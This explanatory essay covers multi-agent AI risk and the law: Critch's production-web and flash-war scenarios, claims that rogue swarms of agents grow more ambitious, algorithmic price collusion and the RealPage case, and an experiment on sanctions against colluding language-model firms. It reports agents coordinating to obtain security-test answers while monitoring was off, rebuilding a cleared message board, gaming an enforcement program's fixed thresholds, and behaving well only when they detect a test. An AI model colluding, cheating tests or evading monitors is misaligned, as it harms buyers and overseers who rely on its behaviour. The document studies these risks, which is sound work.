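Critch loosely describes the objective of the companies in his scenario as "maximizing production", but what counts as more production depends on who has money. Suppose a field can either grow food or house computers. People would pay £900 a year for the food, and an automated company would pay £600 for the space, so the owner grows food. If people's incomes fall by half, they can offer only £450, and the owner rents the field to the company. In both cases, the field goes to its most valuable use as measured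 in money. Nothing in this market protects people from losing the food, even though no one in it intends to harm them.

Some people object that such a system has no stable goal, so it could not pursue anything to the point of catastrophe. The example of the two households' shopping supports this objection, since it showed that consistent individual choices can add up to an inconsistent total. The example of the field is a partial reply, because people can go hungry without the market having a goal, and the flash crash didn't require one either.

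But the objection does weaken the claim that the process is robust. If a government restored people's incomes, they could again offer £900, and the same market would switch the field back to food. Building more flats would also end the apparent resistance to the rent cap. The process responds to what people can pay, and it has no tendency to prevent changes in who has money. Any resistance would have to come from companies or programs that stood to lose from the change and could act to prevent it, for example by lobbying.

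Losing economic influence also does not automatically mean losing support. Most children and many pensioners produce nothing for sale, and other people still feed them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the people who feed them have influence because they have jobs and votes, and because armies need them. Nobody has seen what happens when hardly anyone has such influence, so both sides are extrapolating.

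### Would obedient software be enough?

In Critch's story, the automated companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from their training. That sounds like an ordinary fault in each program. If a company's software did what its shareholders wanted, it would presumably warn them that the drinking water was running out and spend some of the profits on more water. On this view, the main danger is misaligned individual systems, meaning ones that don't do what their owners want. Making each system honest and obedient would prevent most of the harm attributed to the aggregate.

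The usual reply is that obedient software follows the instructions that competition leads its owners to give. The board that gave up its Friday reviews chose to do so, and its software obeyed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole can drift away from human interests while every AI system follows its instructions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* makes a similar point about groups of agents that each stay within their rules, and says its own design does not address the problem.

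The two agents that could leak customer records only by working together showed that this much is clearly possible. Extinction is a much bigger claim. If the software is honest, leaders and owners would have to receive accurate warnings and still fail to agree to stop. Critch's "flash war" suggests how events might move too fast for them to agree. Two countries each set up a system to detect attacks and retaliate with everything they have, hoping to deter the other. One detector malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one version the retaliation is automatic, and in another, people carry it out as publicly instructed. Neither country wanted a war, and a more obedient system would only have retaliated more reliably.

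But a better detector would have helped, and so would an adviser that gave both governments an honest estimate of the chance of a false alarm. Reliable individual systems therefore seem likely to remove much of the risk, especially the slow kind that leaves time for warnings. How much would remain is a matter of judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. These are his personal estimates and can't be calculated from the production-web stories.

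### Do groups of agents grow more ambitious?

Groups of AI agents that escape their owners' control are often called rogue swarms. Anderson, loosely following a post by Hu and Mallen, argues that such groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Unlike the companies in the production web, these agents intend their actions, but nobody intends the gradual change in the kind of goal the group pursues. Anderson describes three ways this change could happen.

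The first is how groups form. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone, and so more likely to recruit others. Suppose ten of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals. If 2% of the ordinary agents and 90% of the ambitious ones get stuck, about 20 ordinary agents and nine ambitious ones seek help. The ambitious agents are 1% of the total but 31% of those seeking allies. If better software cuts the ordinary failure rate to 0.1%, only one ordinary agent gets stuck, and the ambitious share rises to 90%. This is why Anderson expects the effect to strengthen as agents improve. The effect depends on some agents having ambitious goals, and on those goals staying difficult while ordinary ones get easier.

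Drift could then change an existing group. If its members occasionally pick up new goals, those that require more influence may spread further because they give an agent more reason to persuade others. Anderson calls this part more speculative and says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily after accounting for how often agents try to spread them. He also cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the risks from ideas spreading between agents are currently easy to reduce.

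If supervisors or accidents keep destroying groups, selection will tend to favour those that are persistent and well hidden. Anderson infers that the surviving groups will also be more ambitious, but this doesn't follow without a further assumption. A group trying to get only a little extra computing time may be easier to hide than one trying to get a whole data centre, so frequent inspections could favour modest goals instead.

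Anderson admits that the Hugging Face attack gives "mixed evidence". The agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, as the formation argument predicts. After OpenAI cleared their original message board without noticing what it was, the agents eventually set it up again, so the group could recover from a disturbance. But its goal didn't grow. By Anderson's account, the agents were still trying to get the answers to their security test after hundreds of them had joined in. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident provides little evidence about which groups would survive inspection.

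There is also little evidence about where new goals would come from. Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no software agents yet set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. The agents in the July attack also had such a goal, which was to do well on a test. Researchers could study drift directly by giving a few members of a large group goals of different sizes, leaving the group to work, and then recording which goals the other members had adopted.

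## Law and control when nobody intended the outcome

American cartel law requires an agreement between competitors, and much of the law on market manipulation requires intent. Two pricing programs that learn separately to keep prices high may break neither law, no matter how much their customers overpay. Governments can close this gap by changing what counts as an offence or by changing the markets in which such programs operate.

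### Agreement and intent

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read all three words as requiring an agreement. Two gas station owners who watch each other's signs and knowingly keep their prices high don't break this law unless they have agreed to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, so customers can't proceed with a case by alleging only that rivals behaved alike.

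Software makes little legal difference when people use it to carry out an agreement. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, which sold posters on Amazon, £163,371 for agreeing with a rival that neither would undercut the other. The companies had set their repricing software to carry out that agreement, whereas a pair of Q-learners has no such agreement behind it.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement. It used this power against makers of a petrol additive whose pricing practices made it easy to keep prices alike, but an appeals court ruled against it in 1984. The court said that without an agreement, the Commission needed some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Under that test, a shop that buys software to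 raise its profits has a legitimate business reason.

Language-model agents that write to each other are a different case. American contract law has long accepted that programs can make contracts for their owners, and a Connecticut statute provides that they can do so even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. If courts apply the same reasoning to cartels, the three vending-machine agents that settled on a minimum price of $2.15 made an agreement between their owners. It would be odd if an agent could commit its owner to buy a thousand bottles of water but not to a price for selling them. However, criminal cartel cases normally depend on what people knew, so a court might accept this argument only in a claim for damages.

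American commodities law has a similar gap on manipulation. It defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. Navinder Sarao had that intent. The simulated market maker that learned to place misleading orders was not instructed to mislead anyone, and its owner might truthfully say he didn't know it was doing so. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation avoids this problem by covering orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, without requiring a regulator to prove what the trader intended.

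### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose something close to the European approach for AI in general. They worry that a company could escape liability by giving a job to a program that has no intentions. Courts already have to judge people whose minds they can't read. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who knew that harm was practically certain as having intended it. In other cases, such as negligence, they ignore the actual intention and compare the conduct with that of a reasonable person.

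Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, they would require the people who design, maintain and use a program to take reasonable care. The program itself would never be the defendant. Its owner would be liable for what it does on the owner's behalf, for careless training or supervision, and for offering it to others when harm was foreseeable.

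Their main argument is that when the law requires proof of a state of mind, it does so to protect people's liberty. Someone who criticises a politician may get a fact wrong, and if every mistake led to damages, people would say less. American law therefore protects honest mistakes about public figures, even though this can harm those figures' reputations. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be silenced by fear of a lawsuit.

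A reasonable-care standard would work well for spoofing. A firm whose program places orders for their effect on other traders would be liable if it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent that. Ayres and Balkin mention a 2023 bill by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner that would have dropped the intent requirement for securities violations by AI unless the firm had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

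Presuming intention would do less about high prices, because the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and a presumed intention isn't an agreement. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, not to cartels. A legislature could go further by making owners liable whenever their programs foreseeably keep prices high. But then a shopkeeper could lawfully match her rival's price by hand and break the law by letting a program do the same. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a person with a program shouldn't lighten anyone's duty, which doesn't by itself justify a heavier one.

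Fear of lawsuits may also lead a seller to avoid software that would have lowered her prices, because she can't predict how it will behave against her rivals' software. Ayres and Balkin's copyright proposal suggests a remedy. It would protect companies that take specified steps to reduce the risk of infringement. A similar rule for pricing might protect a seller who had tested her program against several others and kept it from retaliating. That would limit her liability but leave some harm uncompensated. In the flash crash, for example, most of the traders could probably have shown that they took reasonable care.

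Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to call an AI's conduct intentional. They cite experiments in which agents kept to their goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Responsibility would still pass to people and companies, and the AI would not need to become a legal person. Their approach applies better to an agent that wrote down a plan to fix prices than to a table of Q-values.

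### RealPage and the rules on shared software

American authorities have concentrated on software that competitors share. RealPage, a Texas company, recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of agreement that the government alleged under section 1. Landlords allegedly agreed to share private data, such as new leases and expected occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. They also allegedly agreed to align rents by signing up for software designed to do so. As evidence that RealPage and landlords knew the software was designed to align rents, the complaint quoted a phrase they had used about a rising tide and all ships.

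Some of the alignment came from how the software limited its recommendations. It would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the matching ceiling. With a floor of $1,400 and a ceiling of $1,600, for example, a landlord with many empty flats would never get a recommendation of $1,350, while one with a full building might get $1,650. Software like this pushes average rents up even if no landlord thinks about the others.

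Under the settlement, RealPage can't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Each landlord must set the limits on price movements, and the limits must be symmetrical. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. The government can inspect the code, and a monitor will check compliance for at least three years of a seven-year term.

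A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026. RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina is continuing its own case. In October another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the money comes from 41 landlords and property managers and that the claims against RealPage continue. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the case as settled, but the court order it quotes dismisses the claims only against the defendants who settled.

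Critics doubt that the settlement with the government will change rents much. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement's terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. Lee Hepner, an antitrust lawyer quoted by Common Dreams, objected: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Landlords could adapt by publishing figures they used to send in privately. If the landlords of hundreds of buildings then fed the same listings into the same model, their rents might still move together.

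Courts may not see a violation in that. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software didn't restrain trade. The guests who sued had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another.

AB 325, a California law enacted in October 2025, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The data need not be private, so two shops that use copies of the same language model to track each other's prices might well meet the definition. But using such a method is illegal only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price.

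The greater change may be to what a customer must show at the start of a case. A notice from the California Energy Commission (2026) quotes the new rule that a complaint need only make an agreement plausible and need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe the bill as prohibiting the same conduct as before under a lower pleading standard. More cases should therefore reach the exchange of documents, which may reveal an agreement. If no agreement exists, the customer will still lose. An analysis for legislators, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, says that businesses with their own pricing tools "remain unaffected".

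New York's law covers only rented homes but goes further there. It applies to software that collects rents or other lease data from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such advice counts as colluding, even without a separate agreement. The law does not cover landlords who each train their own program.

British authorities can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if its features harm competition, even if every firm in it has obeyed the law. In 2014, after a two-year investigation, the Competition Commission (one of the CMA's predecessors) concluded that Britain's largest cement producers were coordinating, without finding that they had made an agreement. It ordered one of them to sell a cement plant and restricted the letters and market data that producers could use to follow one another's plans.

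| Rule | Software that competitors share | Programs that learn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Yes, if there is an agreement | No |
| Government's RealPage settlement | RealPage's software only | No |
| California's AB 325 | Yes, with an agreement or coercion | No |
| New York's law | Yes, for rented homes | No |
| UK market investigations | Yes | Yes, after an investigation |

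A two-year investigation works better in a cement market than in one where software sets prices, because sellers may replace their programs several times before it ends. The state laws give sellers a reason to replace shared software with separate programs that learn to keep prices high on their own.

### Testing prices for collusion

The law could cover separate programs by banning a type of behaviour. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Investigators could read a program's code or test how it responds to a rival's price cut. But the experiments with Q-learners suggest this test would be difficult to apply. Most pairs responded to a forced price rise in the same way as to a cut, and Rosa and Tom's programs kept prices high without punishing anyone.

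In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed testing a seller's results instead. The regulator uses the data that a seller's program has collected to check whether swapping one price for another would have earned noticeably more, which is much the same standard that Tom's program failed. Whatever its code looks like, a program should pass if it responds well to its market and fail if it has settled on a price far above its most profitable response.

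Suppose a shop normally charges £5 and sells ten units a day. On the few days when its program tried £4, it sold 15.

| Cost of each unit | Daily profit at £5 | Daily profit at £4 |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £40 | £45 |
| £2 | £30 | £30 |
| £3 | £20 | £15 |

If a unit costs £1, the shop has been earning £5 a day less than it could, as one would expect of a seller that is holding its price up. If it costs £3, the shop has chosen the more profitable price. A regulator often won't know which cost is right, and under Hartline and colleagues' proposal a seller passes if its prices make sense for some plausible cost. The shop could therefore pass by buying its stock for £3 from a wholesaler with the same owner.

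The test also depends on programs trying different prices. If a program never tries £4, a regulator can't tell what £4 would have earned, so it would have to require programs to try enough prices for the test to work. It also has to check every seller, because one program like Tom's can be enough to keep prices high. Exempting small or foreign sellers could therefore defeat the purpose.

A seller can fail the test without colluding in any ordinary sense, for instance because her program learns slowly. She can also fail it by sensibly avoiding price cuts that she expects to start a price war, although doing so is legal when she sets prices by hand. The test is therefore better suited to licensing pricing software than to proving a crime.

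### Rewarding the seller who undercuts

An online marketplace can change what sellers gain from a low price, so it doesn't need to prove anything about them. If the marketplace in the two sellers' game shows buyers only the cheaper seller, or both when their prices match, an undercutter might earn 14 instead of 12. The discount factor needed to sustain the high price would then rise from one third to one half, still far below a patient seller's.

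Suppose a seller that undercuts its rival keeps the display to itself until it raises its price, even if the rival matches the lower price. The undercutter earns 14 in every round, compared with 10 for keeping the price high. The rival can no longer punish it, so the high price collapses however patient the sellers are.

In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied two kinds of platform rules, simple ones and ones that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. In theory, such rules can help buyers even when sellers are perfectly patient and want to collude. In simulations with pricing programs that use Q-learning, a large gain for buyers could require the second kind. Under simpler rules, the programs could adapt by taking turns to win the customers, and so share the profits of a high price.

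Sellers on a real marketplace can also adapt by listing a low price and recovering the difference through delivery charges, unless the marketplace ranks them by total price. A seller who can't win back the display may leave, and the remaining seller then has nobody to undercut. The approach also depends on the marketplace wanting low prices, although it often earns a commission on every sale.

### Public rules with sanctions

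*Institutional AI* compared a ban in the prompt with outside enforcement in a market where two language-model agents each ran a firm. In every round, each firm chose how much of products A and B to make. The price of a product fell as total output rose. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of results and kept notes, but they couldn't communicate.

The design follows an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which one firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has these costs reversed. Each product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms make of it. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both prices are about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper product and leaving the other to its rival, both prices rise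 to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Either could then gain $200 a round by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, as long as the rival didn't respond.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

1. The agents had no rules about competition.
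2. Each agent's prompt prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring its decisions.
3. The agents were subject to published rules with automatic sanctions.

In the third condition, a simple program with fixed thresholds checked the public results for signs of collusion, such as a firm that specialised heavily or dominated one product. The first violation led to a warning. Further violations led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally to suspension from the market. Firms could regain their standing by behaving well for a few rounds. Every round, each agent read its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. Nothing in the system changed the quantities the agents chose.

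The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their Nash equilibrium levels.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

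The ban made almost no difference to the average score. It lowered the score for pairs of Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT agents from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score for all six pairings.

The researchers explain the result by deterrence. Sanctions deter collusion if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, is at least the gain from colluding. In the example, dividing the market gains each firm $356 a round. A fine of 35% of $1,800 is $630, which would remove the gain if imposed in about 56% of rounds. A fine of 100% would remove it if imposed in only 20%. The agents did not learn to avoid sanctions altogether. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

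The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Agents in the third condition also received repeated, personal advice to diversify, which those with the ban did not. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would show how much the fines contributed. The enforcement program also checked for the same signs that the researchers used to score the runs, so agents could improve their scores without making buyers better off. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that.

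Agents could exploit this overlap. Suppose both firms in the example made 30 units of each product. Output and prices would be the same as under market division, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than in the Nash equilibrium. But neither firm would specialise or dominate a product, so the score would be 0. The enforcement program might still detect the arrangement, because it also checked for firms whose outputs stayed unusually alike.

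The thresholds also allow some market concentration above the Nash equilibrium level. One condition for regaining good standing was that the squares of the two firms' market shares add up to no more than 0.65. A firm with 77% of a product's market would meet this condition, although its equilibrium share is 64%. The researchers warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Their system makes it easy to revise the rules and compare versions, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

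### Halts, variety and group tests

Exchanges can stop runaway feedback by pausing trading. In 2010, a five-second pause ended the fall in the E-mini. American regulators then introduced automatic limits for individual shares, and trading across the whole stock market now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to return.

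Traders can adapt to a rule that halts trading by selling before the halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. As prices approached a limit, anyone who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell at once, and many observers thought this sped up the fall. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

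A halt would also do little about two pricing programs that return to high prices after a disturbance, because they would resume where they left off. Replacing one of them might work better, at least until the new pair learned to coordinate.

Variety among models should help when the danger is that agents make the same mistake or sell at the same moment. It is a much less reliable remedy for high prices. In *Institutional AI*'s first condition, mixed pairs scored higher on average (3.22) than pairs of the same model (2.98), and different models had already kept prices up together in Lee's markets. Variety is also hard to maintain. If one model clearly earns more than the others, most sellers will want it, and those forced by a rule to use a worse one would object.

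Developers can also test agents in groups before releasing them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus, recommend adversarial tests of several agents working together and monitoring of groups of agents after release. They say safety practices for such groups are still being researched.

Testing groups of agents is difficult partly because there are so many possible groups. Twenty products can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five, and each model update or new tool adds more combinations to test. A developer could test the most common combinations and those with the most dangerous tools, but competitors may not give it access to their agents. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so a group might behave well in the test and differently afterwards. A group that passed could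 also change as its members learned from one another, which is a reason to repeat the tests after release with the agents' accumulated notes left in place.
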